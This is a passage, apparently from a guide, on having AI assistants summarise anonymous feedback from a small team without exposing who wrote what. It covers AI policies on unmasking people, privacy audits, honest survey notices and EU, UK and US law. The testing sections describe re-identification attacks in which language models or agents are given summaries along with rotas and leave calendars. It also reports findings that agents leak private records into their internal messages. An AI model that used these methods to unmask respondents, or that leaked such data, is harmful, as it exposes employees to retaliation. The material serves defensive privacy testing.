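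Under another, more permissive rule, models should generally agree to summarise, translate or reformat sensitive material that the user has supplied, on the assumption that the user has the right to use it. In one example, a model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. A manager who pastes in the survey can therefore expect a summary. The rule would not cover naming the writer, because it applies only to material the user supplied and the name would be an inference. The case would be less clear if the manager also pasted in the roster and asked the assistant to match the two.

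The *Model Spec* is more directly useful on how to refuse. It tells models not to confirm or deny anything about confidential material and says a refusal should not give any of it away. In one example, a user asks whether the model's hidden instructions contain a particular word, which they do. The approved answer is a plain refusal, because "yes" would reveal the secret and "no" would be a lie. An organisation can apply this to survey authorship by marking it confidential in the system prompt.

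OpenAI also warns against applying instructions silently if that would mislead the user. A summary that omits themes that few people raised should state the rule, for example with the sentence "This summary includes only themes that at least three people raised." The sentence should appear even when nothing has been left out. If it appeared only when a theme was omitted, it would reveal that somebody had raised another theme.

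OpenAI has since revised the document, including in December 2025, when it added principles for users under 18 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In the October version, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for the people who use its products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It forbids using Claude to identify or unmask people from anonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It also forbids tracking people without their consent through their communications, including messages collected in the past. Anonymised analysis is allowed if it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose.

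A manager who unmasked a respondent to punish them would break the first of these rules. It is less clear whether a curious manager would break it, because the rule depends on purpose and an assistant can rarely tell what a manager will do with a name. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* similarly prohibits using agents to monitor people's online activity or behaviour without notice or consent. A company that lets an agent compare survey comments with old team messages should consider whether its staff have agreed to that.

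A separate document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, governs Claude's own behaviour. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may need to weigh, which leaves room for judgement in each case. It also warns that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. These documents give an organisation reasons to expect some caution from a model, but whoever sets up the survey still has to provide the fixed reply and set the limits on access.

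### When identifying someone may be justified

Suppose one response reads, "If I get one more Tuesday night, somebody is going to get hurt." The writer may be threatening the manager, warning that they are too tired to deploy software safely, or close to harming themselves. Each possibility is a serious reason to find out who wrote it, because someone may need protection or help before the next shift.

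The usual safeguards could make matters worse here, because only one person raised the problem and a minimum number of people per theme would remove it from the summary. The model that labels the themes should therefore flag possible threats, dangers and signs of self-harm before the program counts anything. The flagged comment should go to a named contact outside the team, and the model shouldn't try to work out who wrote it.

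OpenAI similarly instructs its models to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping. When a user reports a stranger waiting outside their home at night, the model should advise them to call the emergency services but not announce that it is calling the police itself. By analogy, a survey assistant should make sure a responsible person sees the comment and leave the decision about identification to that person.

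That person needs to read the comment first, because software will sometimes flag harmless remarks. If eight people each answer six questions and the model flags 1% of harmless answers, there is a 38% chance of at least one false alarm. Automatically revealing the writer of every flagged comment would soon expose people who had only used a figure of speech.

The contact can often reduce the danger without learning who the writer is. They could suspend the Tuesday deployments for a week, warn anyone who may be at risk and send the whole team details of urgent help. If the survey tool can relay messages anonymously, the contact can ask the writer what they meant. These steps may not be enough if the threat is specific or someone's life may be in danger, because delay could then do more harm than identifying the writer.

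In that case, the organisation should use the survey system's record of who answered, if one exists. An assistant's guess based on shifts or writing style might be wrong, which would put an innocent colleague under suspicion and leave the real writer without help. If there is no record, trained investigators might use such a guess as a lead, but it would be weak grounds for disciplining anyone. Anthropic's rule against unmasking does not clearly forbid identifying a writer to protect someone, but searching the team's messages for a match could still conflict with its rule on tracking.

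The main objection to any exception is that managers may apply it too broadly. A manager could describe harsh criticism as threatening, or call a report of unsafe work a security matter to find out who made it. Whoever decides whether the exception applies should be outside the team's chain of command and preferably need a second person's agreement. They should use it only for a serious and immediate danger that they can't deal with in another way. Respondents should know about the exception before they answer.

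If the two agree, the survey administrator can look up the response and give the name only to the people who will act on it. The administrator should record who asked, why, and who learned the name. The team's manager may need to know if they are in danger, but doesn't automatically need the name. The chat assistant should have no part in this, and if the manager asks it who wrote the comment, it should give its usual reply.

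## Testing a summary before it is shared

Someone who has set a minimum group size, rewritten the comments and limited which files the assistant can use may still have missed a clue to a person's identity. The most direct check is to try to identify people from the finished summary, using what the manager knows, before the manager reads it.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies have tried to identify people from AI-written summaries. Most re-identification studies give the attacker the original text, and researchers who examine summaries usually measure something easier to count than correct identifications.

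In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) put invented names, dates, places and other details into anonymised medical records and refugee court cases. They then had six language models summarise the documents and counted the personal details in the summaries. The models often repeated some of these details, even when the prompt asked for a private summary. Two doctors who summarised 74 of the medical records protected the patients' privacy much better. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

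In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 invented conversations and grouped the conversations by topic. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 groups containing planted strings had at least one in their summaries. None appeared after Mehta required at least 25 conversations per group and masked identifiers. But the masking program had patterns for the planted strings, so this result was likely. Mehta acknowledges that such masking misses descriptions that could identify someone.

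Other researchers test whether a reader can infer a trait from a summary. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes a classifier trained to guess a person's recorded race from generated summaries. The researchers also counted how often the summaries mentioned race outright, which helps distinguish explicit disclosure from inference.

The closest thing to a full re-identification test is an audit in which testers from Imperial College London failed to identify any Claude users from the output of Anthropic Insights. Anthropic gave them $1,000 in Claude credits and a written account of the attacks it wanted to rule out, but they were outsiders working with descriptions that each covered many users. There seems to be no published test in which an attacker had a summary about a small team along with its member list and work schedule, so an organisation that wants to know how safe its own summaries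 are will have to run one itself.

### Running a rehearsal

This test can use answers from volunteers who have agreed to take part and to let the tester know who wrote what, or it can use an invented team with its own rota, leave calendar and chat history. The real survey is a poor choice because checking the guesses would require knowing who wrote each comment, which respondents were promised would stay secret.

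Volunteers have real habits and colleagues, but they may write more carefully than they would in an anonymous survey, which would make the summary look safer than it is. Testing with an invented team exposes nobody, but the test includes only the clues its inventor thought of.

The test has five steps:

1. Write down who will read the summary, what they know and what would count as a failure.
2. Have the assistant summarise the rehearsal answers with the same prompt, settings and safeguards as in the real survey.
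3. Give a strong model the summary, the roster and the reader's side knowledge. For the support team's manager, this means the rota, the leave calendar, past messages and notes on what people have said in meetings.
4. For each statement in the summary, ask the model to rank all eight people, explain its first choice and state its confidence.
5. Start a new conversation and repeat the questions without the summary, giving the model only the survey question that each statement answers.

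A summary should be able to fail the test even if the tester can't name the right person. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it narrows the possibilities to a small set of real people. The support team could fail a summary if fewer than five people plausibly fit any statement in it. The tester should also repeat the test for other readers, such as the night workers.

If the model refuses to name anyone, the summary hasn't passed. The manager could use a different model or work out the answer unaided.

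The fifth step shows how much the summary adds to what the reader already suspects. If both times the model names the person who argued about the rota, the summary has not helped the model choose between people, although it may still confirm that somebody complained. Annamalai and colleagues made this comparison in their attack on a copy of Clio. Their cautious attacker answered for only some patients, who might have been easier to identify, so they also tested a guesser without the summaries on those patients. When the copy ran on Claude models, the guesser was right for 23.5% of them and the attacker was right for all of them.

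The tester should also check that the summary is still useful, because a summary with no information would pass every privacy test. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a rehearsal, the tester can similarly check whether the summary still includes the main complaints.

### Four measures

Suppose the rehearsal summary contains eight statements, one from each person. The tester runs the model ten times with the summary and ten times without it. The table shows invented results, with the first three rows taken from the first run of each kind:

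| Measure | With the summary | Without the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first guesses (chance would give 1) | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Precision among guesses with high confidence | 2 of 4 | No such guesses |
| People wrongly named with high confidence | 2 | 0 |
| Worst-placed person: runs in which the model named them correctly | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The chance of guessing correctly at random is higher if several people raised the same theme. If four of the eight complained about handover notes, a random guess has a 50% chance of naming one of them.

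Precision matters because a manager is more likely to act on a confident guess. Models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so the tester should use the rehearsal to find out how often that model's "high" confidence guesses are correct. The tester should also count wrong names separately, because the manager might blame each of those colleagues for someone else's comment.

The last measure is necessary because average accuracy can look low even when one person is fully exposed. Suppose the model identifies the writer of the Tuesday night comment every time and does no better than chance on the other seven people. Its average accuracy is (1 + 7 × 0.125) / 8, or 23%, which is not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

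Mehta's results show how much the leak rate depends on whether it is calculated per string or per group. The summaries that quoted conversations leaked 51 of 1,835 planted strings, or 2.8%, but in the same run, 96% of the groups containing planted strings had at least one leak.

An attacker whose first guess is wrong may still have narrowed the possibilities to a few people. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, therefore measure how many names an attacker must list to be reasonably sure of including the right one. They first run the attacker on texts where the right name is known, then use the results to decide where to cut off the list for new texts.

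A simple version uses only the rankings. Suppose nine volunteers from similar teams each write one comment, and the model never ranks the right person below third. For a tenth comment of the same kind, the model's top three names will include the writer with a probability of at least 90%, because before anyone sees the results, each of the ten comments is equally likely to be the one whose writer the model ranks lowest. With n practice comments the guarantee is n / (n + 1), so eight comments guarantee only 89%, and a 95% guarantee requires 19. A summary that is supposed to leave at least five plausible candidates has failed if three names are enough to include the writer this reliably.

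### How much one team can prove

Luck could easily explain three correct guesses out of eight. If the model must use each name once and matches the names to the comments at random, it will get one right on average, however many people there are. With eight people, the probability of getting at least three right is about 8%, and the probability of getting at least four right is about 2%.

A reassuring result from one team is equally weak evidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of identifying the writer of each of the team's eight comments, more than twice the rate from random guessing, and its guesses are independent. About a quarter of the time, it would still match at most one comment to the right writer.

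More comments seem to solve the problem. If each of the eight people writes five comments, random guessing should identify the writers of about five of the 40 comments. Suppose the model gets 14 right. If its guesses were independent, the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be about one in 4,600.

But comments by the same person aren't independent trials. Suppose the model uses style to sort all 40 comments correctly into eight bundles, one per person, but can't match the styles to people, so it assigns the bundles at random. The five comments in each bundle are then either all right or all wrong. Getting at least 14 right therefore takes at least three correct bundles, and the probability of that is again 8%. In this extreme case, 40 comments provide no more evidence than eight.

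Most real tests will fall between these extremes. An ordinary program can allow for the problem by keeping each person's comments together, reassigning the eight names in the answer key in all 40,320 possible orders, and rescoring the model's guesses each time. If the model scores 14 or more under only a few of these orders, its result is unlikely to be luck.

Testing more teams helps more than collecting extra comments from the same people. If the model gets three of eight matches right in each of three teams, it has nine correct matches, compared with the three expected by chance. The probability of getting at least nine by chance is about 0.4%.

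A tester doesn't need statistics to reject a summary that clearly identifies someone. If the model picks out an employee as the only one who works nights and came back from leave this year, the tester can check this against the roster. One confirmed identification is enough to fail the summary, even if the model's other seven guesses were wrong.

### Asking people who know the group

A model can compare a summary with a year of rotas, but it may miss a phrase that someone who knows the group might recognise as typical of one member.

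Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, developed a rating scale based on what a knowledgeable insider might recognise. Anonpsy is a system that rewrites psychiatric case histories, changing a patient's circumstances and life events while keeping the symptoms and their order. The table adds examples of how a team might apply the scale to the comment about Tuesday nights:

| Score | Meaning in the study | Example from a team summary |
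|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | Only general features in common with the original | "Workload is a concern" |
| 2, minimal | Similar themes, but too little detail to identify the person | "Out-of-hours work could be shared more fairly" |
| 3, moderate | An insider might suspect who it is | "One person finds the night deployments unfair" |
| 4, high | As for 3, plus a concrete detail such as an exact date, a place or a rare event | "One person finds the Tuesday night deployments unfair" |
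| 5, very high | A paraphrase of the same story with several such details | "One person has had repeated Tuesday night deployments since returning from leave" |

Five psychiatrists each rated ten cases. For each case, they read the original and then two rewritten versions in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. Anonpsy produced one version. The same language model produced the other without Anonpsy's structured outline of the case, but with instructions to change identifying details and then check its own work. The psychiatrists chose the version that felt closer to the original and scored both.

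Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.54 and never scored above 3. The ordinary rewrites averaged 2.80, and the psychiatrists judged them closer to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons. Some psychiatrists described an ordinary rewrite as little more than a paraphrase, because it kept the same sequence of treatments and side effects. A summary can expose someone in the same way if it retells their experience in order, even with every date removed.

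Anonpsy also had weaknesses. Two psychiatrists gave one of its versions a 3 because it mentioned Lyme disease, explaining that clinicians often refer to a patient with a rare diagnosis by that diagnosis.

The 50 comparisons are weaker evidence than they may seem. Lim and Kim say in one place that each psychiatrist had a different set of cases, but elsewhere they describe all five rating the same case. If the psychiatrists shared ten cases, the five ratings of each case are not independent of one another.

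The psychiatrists also didn't know the patients and had just read the original stories, which came from a published collection of teaching cases. The study therefore tested whether a rewritten story resembled its source, not whether a colleague would recognise the person in it.

A team should reverse the order, so that people guess before they see the original comments. The tester could ask two or three people who know the volunteers but don't manage them, such as former teammates, to take part separately. Before reading the summary, each of them names the person they would expect to complain about each topic. They then read the summary, guess again and state their confidence. After that, they see the original comments and score each statement from 1 to 5. The volunteers should know in advance who will be guessing.

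A model prompted to act as an insider is a poor substitute for these people. When Lim and Kim gave GPT-5 the original stories and asked it to respond as someone who knew the patient, it also rated Anonpsy better, but by only 0.33 points across 90 cases, compared with 1.26 points in the psychiatrists' smaller sample.

### How a test can mislead

Testing with an attacker who knows too little is the easiest way to get a false pass. *AgentDoxx* notes that earlier tests of anonymised text used models without web search, and even a model with web search can't see a team's rota. Huang, Haffari and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters by having an attacker match anonymised texts to a list of 1,268 case records. On the same texts, the attacker's first choice was right 5% of the time when the attacker had only basic information about each case, and 97% of the time when it had keywords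 from each case.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one. For a team, that means giving the model every file the manager can open, even those the manager is unlikely to check.

Testing with an old model can also make a summary look safer than it is. Desai and colleagues found that newer models are much better at identifying who wrote a text. The tester should use the strongest model available, even if a cheaper one writes the summaries.

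Testing a single summary is misleading if the assistant writes a new one for each request. Liu and colleagues used 200 runs when they tested Urania for leaks. A team could manage 20, but even if all 20 show no leaks, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The attacker should also get every summary the reader will have, including last quarter's, so it can compare them.

Finally, a summary can contain no private information even if the steps that produced it exposed some. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested AI agents on invented tasks involving private records. When several agents shared a task, 27.2% of the final outputs contained private information that the task didn't require. In a further 41.7% of runs, the final output contained no such information, but the agents' messages to each other or their shared memory did. The models were older ones, such as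 GPT-4o, and the researchers counted these internal leaks even if no outsider saw them. For a survey, the tester should check which comments and respondent codes remain in logs, saved drafts and messages between models, and who can open them.

### When to repeat the test

The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the survey questions or the files the assistant can open. It should also do so when someone joins or leaves the team, or when a new reader will see the results. If a second person who has just come back from leave joins the support team, a detail that identified one person may fit two. If one of two night workers leaves, any mention of night work may identify the other.

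Huang, Haffari and colleagues tested what happens when someone relies on old results after conditions change. Using blog posts, they set the length of the attacker's candidate lists so that the lists should include the right author 95% of the time. The lists did so 94% of the time under the original conditions, in which the attacker had ten other posts by each author, but only 83.5% of the time when the attacker had one post by each author.

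If a summary fails, the preparer should edit it and test it again, preferably with a second model that wasn't used in the editing. Otherwise the preparer may remove only the clues the first model used. If a summary passes only narrowly, the preparer also has reason to remove another detail, because the manager can keep the summary and give it to a stronger model next year.

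## What to promise the people summarised, and what the law asks

A rehearsal also shows how much an organisation can honestly promise people before they answer. If a model with the rota and the leave calendar can identify whoever wrote about Tuesday nights, the support team's survey isn't anonymous, even if the invitation describes it that way.

### Anonymous, confidential or identifiable

Feedback is anonymous if nobody, including the people running the survey, can connect an answer to the person who gave it. It is confidential if somebody can make that connection but the organisation limits who may do so and when. It is identifiable if the people who read the answers can also see who gave them.

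A survey that employees think is anonymous may be only confidential. Viva Glint offers confidential and identifiable surveys but no anonymous type, according to Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy*. In a confidential survey, reports show only group results, but the organisation's administrator may be able to see each person's answers, for example to meet a legal duty to give employees their own data. The organisation can switch off this access for each survey. Microsoft's example of an identifiable survey is an exit survey, where the employer needs to read each departing person's answers.

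Microsoft also supplies a standard statement for each type. The confidential version gives the minimum group sizes, mentions any access to individual answers, and asks people to "take care not to identify yourself in the comments". That request is hard to follow unless people know which details are rare. The person who wrote about Tuesday nights may not realise that the comment fits nobody else.

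The support team's organisation can promise different things depending on what the manager will receive:

| What the manager receives | Type of feedback | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| One average score for the team, with no record of who gave which score | Close to anonymous | "Nobody can look up your score. Your manager will see one average for all eight of you." |
| A summary, while human resources keeps the respondent codes | Confidential | "One administrator can see who wrote what. Your manager will see only a summary, but may still guess." |
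| Comments word for word, without names | Confidential, with weak protection | "Your manager will read your exact words and may recognise you." |
| Answers with names | Identifiable | "Your manager will see your name next to your answers." |

Even the first design can reveal every score, for example when the average is 1 out of 5. The survey also can't use personal links or sign-ins, so someone could answer twice.

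For the second design, a full notice could read:

> This survey is confidential but not anonymous, because one administrator in human resources can see who wrote each answer. An AI assistant run by our survey supplier will read the comments without your names and write one summary for the whole team. Your manager and the head of department will see the summary but not the comments. The summary will include a subject only if at least three of you raise it, and it will leave out shifts, leave, seniority and dates. Because there are only eight of you, a reader may still guess who raised something. Your manager has agreed not to try to find out, and nobody may use the survey to decide your shifts, appraisal or pay. If a comment suggests a serious and immediate danger, two people outside the team can agree to look up who wrote it. If something has happened only to you, the summary will leave it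 out, but you can take it to Priya in human resources.

The organisation can't promise that the manager won't recognise anyone, but it can forbid the manager to try to find out who said what or to act on a guess. This rule is hard to enforce, since a manager can always give another reason for changing someone's shifts. It still gives an employee grounds for a complaint if the manager mentions a survey comment in their appraisal.

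Everything in the notice has to stay true after the survey closes. If an administrator later lowers the minimum from three to two, or exports the comments for the manager, the organisation breaks its promise to people who can no longer withdraw their answers.

Tickets and chat logs need a different notice, because they already include names and nobody wrote them as confidential feedback. The organisation can make promises only about the summary and its use. It could tell the team: "Each month an AI assistant summarises your tickets to show which problems keep coming back. The summary won't name you, but anyone with access to the ticket queue can look up who handled a request. We won't use the summary to assess individuals."

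### Feedback without a promise of anonymity

For a team of eight, it may be better not to promise anonymity and to offer a person to talk to instead. Someone from another department could speak to each member and agree with them what to pass on. The wording could be: "We can't make a survey of eight people anonymous. Priya will talk to each of you, and she won't pass on anything you say without agreeing the wording with you first, unless someone is in danger."

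This suits the complaint about Tuesday nights. Priya can ask whether the extra shifts began after the return from leave, check the rota, and explain to the writer that mentioning the leave will reveal who complained. The writer may decide that fixing the problem is worth being identified, or ask Priya to review several teams' rotas instead.

Priya should meet all eight people, because if only two book a meeting, the manager may notice who they are. She also has to tell people what she can't keep confidential before they confide in her. For example, they should know if company policy requires her to act on any report of harassment. The arrangement depends on the team trusting one person, who works for the same employer as the manager.

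An outside body avoids that last problem. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of people who work in AI, which several volunteer groups ran without official support from any employer. It covered subjects such as misconduct and pay, and 796 people completed it. The organisers recorded no email or IP addresses. People entered a draw for gift cards on a separate form, so their contact details weren't stored with their answers.

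The organisers reported no group smaller than 30 when they combined employers, and none smaller than ten within a single employer. They merged smaller groups into an "Other" category where they could. They set these rules themselves, and the support team would never appear in the results under them. An outside body can therefore protect a small team well, but it may have to wait for similar complaints from other teams before it can report anything.

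### Whether people speak more freely

An honest notice may discourage some people from answering, and in a small team, losing even one answer can change the summary. Exactly three people complained that on-call swaps come out too late. If one of them keeps quiet because of the notice, the subject falls below the minimum of three and the summary leaves it out.

There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (August 2026) considers a related problem in systems that turn employees' accounts of past failures into lasting records for AI to use. It draws on earlier research suggesting that people keep problems to themselves when speaking up seems risky or pointless. One of the paper's examples is a group of copier technicians who swapped repair stories outside the official documentation. If such stories become dated records that someone can trace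 to a person, the technicians may tell fewer of them. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it.

For a team summary, being useful matters as much as being safe. If a summary is so vague that the manager changes nothing, people may stop answering, even though it protected them well.

Some organisations now use an AI interviewer to collect feedback because they expect people to be more open with software than with a person. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports what 66 people thought of being interviewed by AI about software development. When they compared it with a human interviewer, 28 chose the middle of the scale, 25 leaned towards the human and 13 towards the AI, although the researchers consider the question ambiguous. Curiosity was the most common feeling, chosen by 29 people, and 19 chose comfort. These were research interviews, with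 no employer waiting for a summary, and how people felt about them doesn't show whether they were candid.

A randomised study would be stronger evidence, but the one described in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) does not vary whether people can be identified. Among about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm, it compares employees who have no structured way to give feedback, employees who answer surveys led by people, and employees who talk to an AI interviewer. The researchers note that employees may see the AI as impersonal or as a form of surveillance. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show how much anonymity matters, because the study does not test it separately.

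A large organisation could test this itself by giving the honest notice above to some randomly chosen teams and its usual notice to others. It could then compare how many people answer and how many of them report a problem.

An exaggerated promise of anonymity is also most dangerous for the people who trust it, because they may reveal more. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, cite earlier research in which people who felt more anonymous disclosed more about themselves. In a survey, that could mean more honest complaints but also more details like the return from leave.

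### Warning people before they submit

Krsek and colleagues studied tools that estimate how many people a draft post could describe. For example, a post that reveals its writer is a woman in the US could describe about 170 million people, and adding that she plays tennis cuts this to about 11 million. The researchers wanted to know whether such estimates would help people decide what to share or just frighten them.

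Researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about someone who wants advice online but fears that an ex-partner, an employer or a stranger will identify them. In each strip, the character runs a draft post through a tool that shows the risk of being identified. The researchers had designed five ways of showing this risk, including a plain number, a meter, a low-to-high rating and a score for each detail. Each participant saw three strips and wrote what happened next for each, which gave 132 stories.

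In 98 of the 132 stories (74%), the estimate changed how the character saw the risk, and in 63 of those the character became anxious or distressed. In 11 stories, the character seriously self-censored, such as by wondering whether to post at all. More often, the character edited the post moderately and kept its point. In 79 stories, the character ended up avoiding identification.

Some participants misunderstood the numbers. One was reassured by an estimate that a post fitted about 20 people, because they took it to mean a 1-in-20 chance of being identified. That is the chance only if someone picks at random from the 20. In 32 stories, the character doubted the tool's assessment, often because it was unclear how the tool had reached it.

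These are stories about imaginary people on Reddit, so they show how participants expected a warning to work, not what they would do themselves. The resulting advice still fits a survey form. Krsek and colleagues recommend suggesting a safer wording or another way to get help, explaining where the estimate comes from, avoiding needless alarm, and using plain language. For the comment about Tuesday nights, the form could show:

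> You mention night work and coming back from leave. Your manager may recognise you from this, because the rota and the leave calendar show both. "Night work isn't shared out fairly" would fit more people. If the leave matters to your point, you can keep it in or talk to Priya instead.

The form shouldn't give exact numbers for every detail. An employee could type "since my disciplinary hearing" and learn from the warning how many colleagues have had one. It is safer to warn only about facts the whole team already knows, such as shifts and job titles, and give a general reminder about everything else. The form should also check the draft without storing it.

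### Who is identifiable under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, sets out how to decide whether someone is identifiable. An organisation must consider all the means that it or another person is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person, taking account of the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

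AI has changed all three. Lermen and colleagues can use an agent to identify a forum user for a few dollars, so a search that was once too expensive to be considered likely may now be considered likely. For the support team, the test was always easy to meet. The manager can check the rota and the leave calendar in minutes, so the person who wrote about Tuesday nights is identifiable.

It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts when several organisations handle the same comments. The EU's highest court considered this in September 2025, in a case about an online consultation that was similar in several ways to a staff survey. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara,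 2025) explains how the SRB handled their answers. People first proved who they were, then commented on a separate online form. The staff who read the comments had no access to the identity records. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice then overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The Court was applying the separate data protection law for EU institutions, but Chiara notes that the GDPR's definition of personal data is essentially the same and that the Court interprets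 both in the same way.

The ruling, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), makes three points relevant to surveys. A personal opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, so a comment relates to its writer even if it is only about a rota. Data with codes in place of names can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the writers, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

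The same reasoning gives these results for the support team's original comments:

| Who has the comments | What could identify the writer | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Respondent codes, the rota, the leave calendar | Yes |
| An outside analyst with no codes or staff files | Public records, a web search, writing style | Possibly not, if none of these is likely to work |
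| An outside analyst who passes the comments to the manager | The manager's knowledge of the team | Yes |

The employer can't call the comments anonymous just because human resources keeps the codes from the manager. The SRB separated its staff in a similar way, and the Court still treated it as one organisation that could identify the writers. The last row follows from Chiara's reading of the judgment. On that reading, a recipient can treat coded data as non-personal only if it can't undo the coding or find the writers in another way, and doesn't make the data available to others who could probably identify people.

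Because of the duty to inform, the notice for a survey that uses AI should mention the company that runs the assistant, even if that company receives only comments without names. The sample notice therefore refers to the survey supplier.

The law is less helpful once the preparer has edited the comment. If the manager takes "Night work isn't shared out fairly" to refer to the three night workers, any of the three could have written it. In an earlier example, a manager who remembered an argument about the rota could be 75% sure which of the three had written such a comment. Recital 26 sets no percentage at which a person becomes identifiable, and the Court's test is whether the risk is insignificant in practice, so a lawyer could argue either way about the edited version. An organisation shouldn't rely on winning that argument when it decides what to promise, because a manager may act on a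 guess.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the EU's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EU's data protection authorities objected. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026) that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for data with codes in place of names. Final negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position, so organisations should continue to follow the current definition.

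### Inside knowledge in the UK test

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the ICO's motivated intruder test is a practical way to apply it. The test is whether a determined person could identify someone by ordinary means, without burglary or expert hacking.

The result for the support team depends on who plays the intruder. A stranger would probably find nothing online about the team's shifts or leave, so an organisation that tests only with a stranger could approve a comment that the manager will recognise immediately.

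The ICO considers people with inside knowledge, as its absence statistic example shows, but it doesn't count an educated guess as identification. The original comment identifies its writer, but a suspicion based on who sounded annoyed in a meeting probably doesn't count.

A sensible way to apply the test is to have someone play the manager, with the manager's files, and to record both what they can prove, which matters most for the law, and what they only suspect, which matters most for the promise. The guidance may change. According to the ICO's *Anonymisation*, it is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025.

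### A contrasting rule from US schools

US law on school results relies more on a fixed number. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act, each state sets the minimum number of students a group, such as pupils with disabilities, must have before its results are reported. The state also has to explain how that minimum avoids revealing personal information. Ten is a common choice. In a state that uses ten, a school with eight pupils with disabilities would not publish their results separately.

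The regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main US student privacy law, also treat inside knowledge differently. Indirect clues count as identifying if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use them to identify the student with reasonable certainty. A separate provision covers requests from someone the school believes already knows which student the record concerns.

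Neither law applies to a staff survey, but comparing them shows what each approach would miss. A minimum of ten would stop any report about the support team alone, without anyone having to judge what the manager knows. But it would allow a report on a team of 12 to quote the comment about Tuesday nights. The test for indirect clues would not count what the manager learned by signing the return-to-work form, although that kind of knowledge is the most likely to identify the writer.
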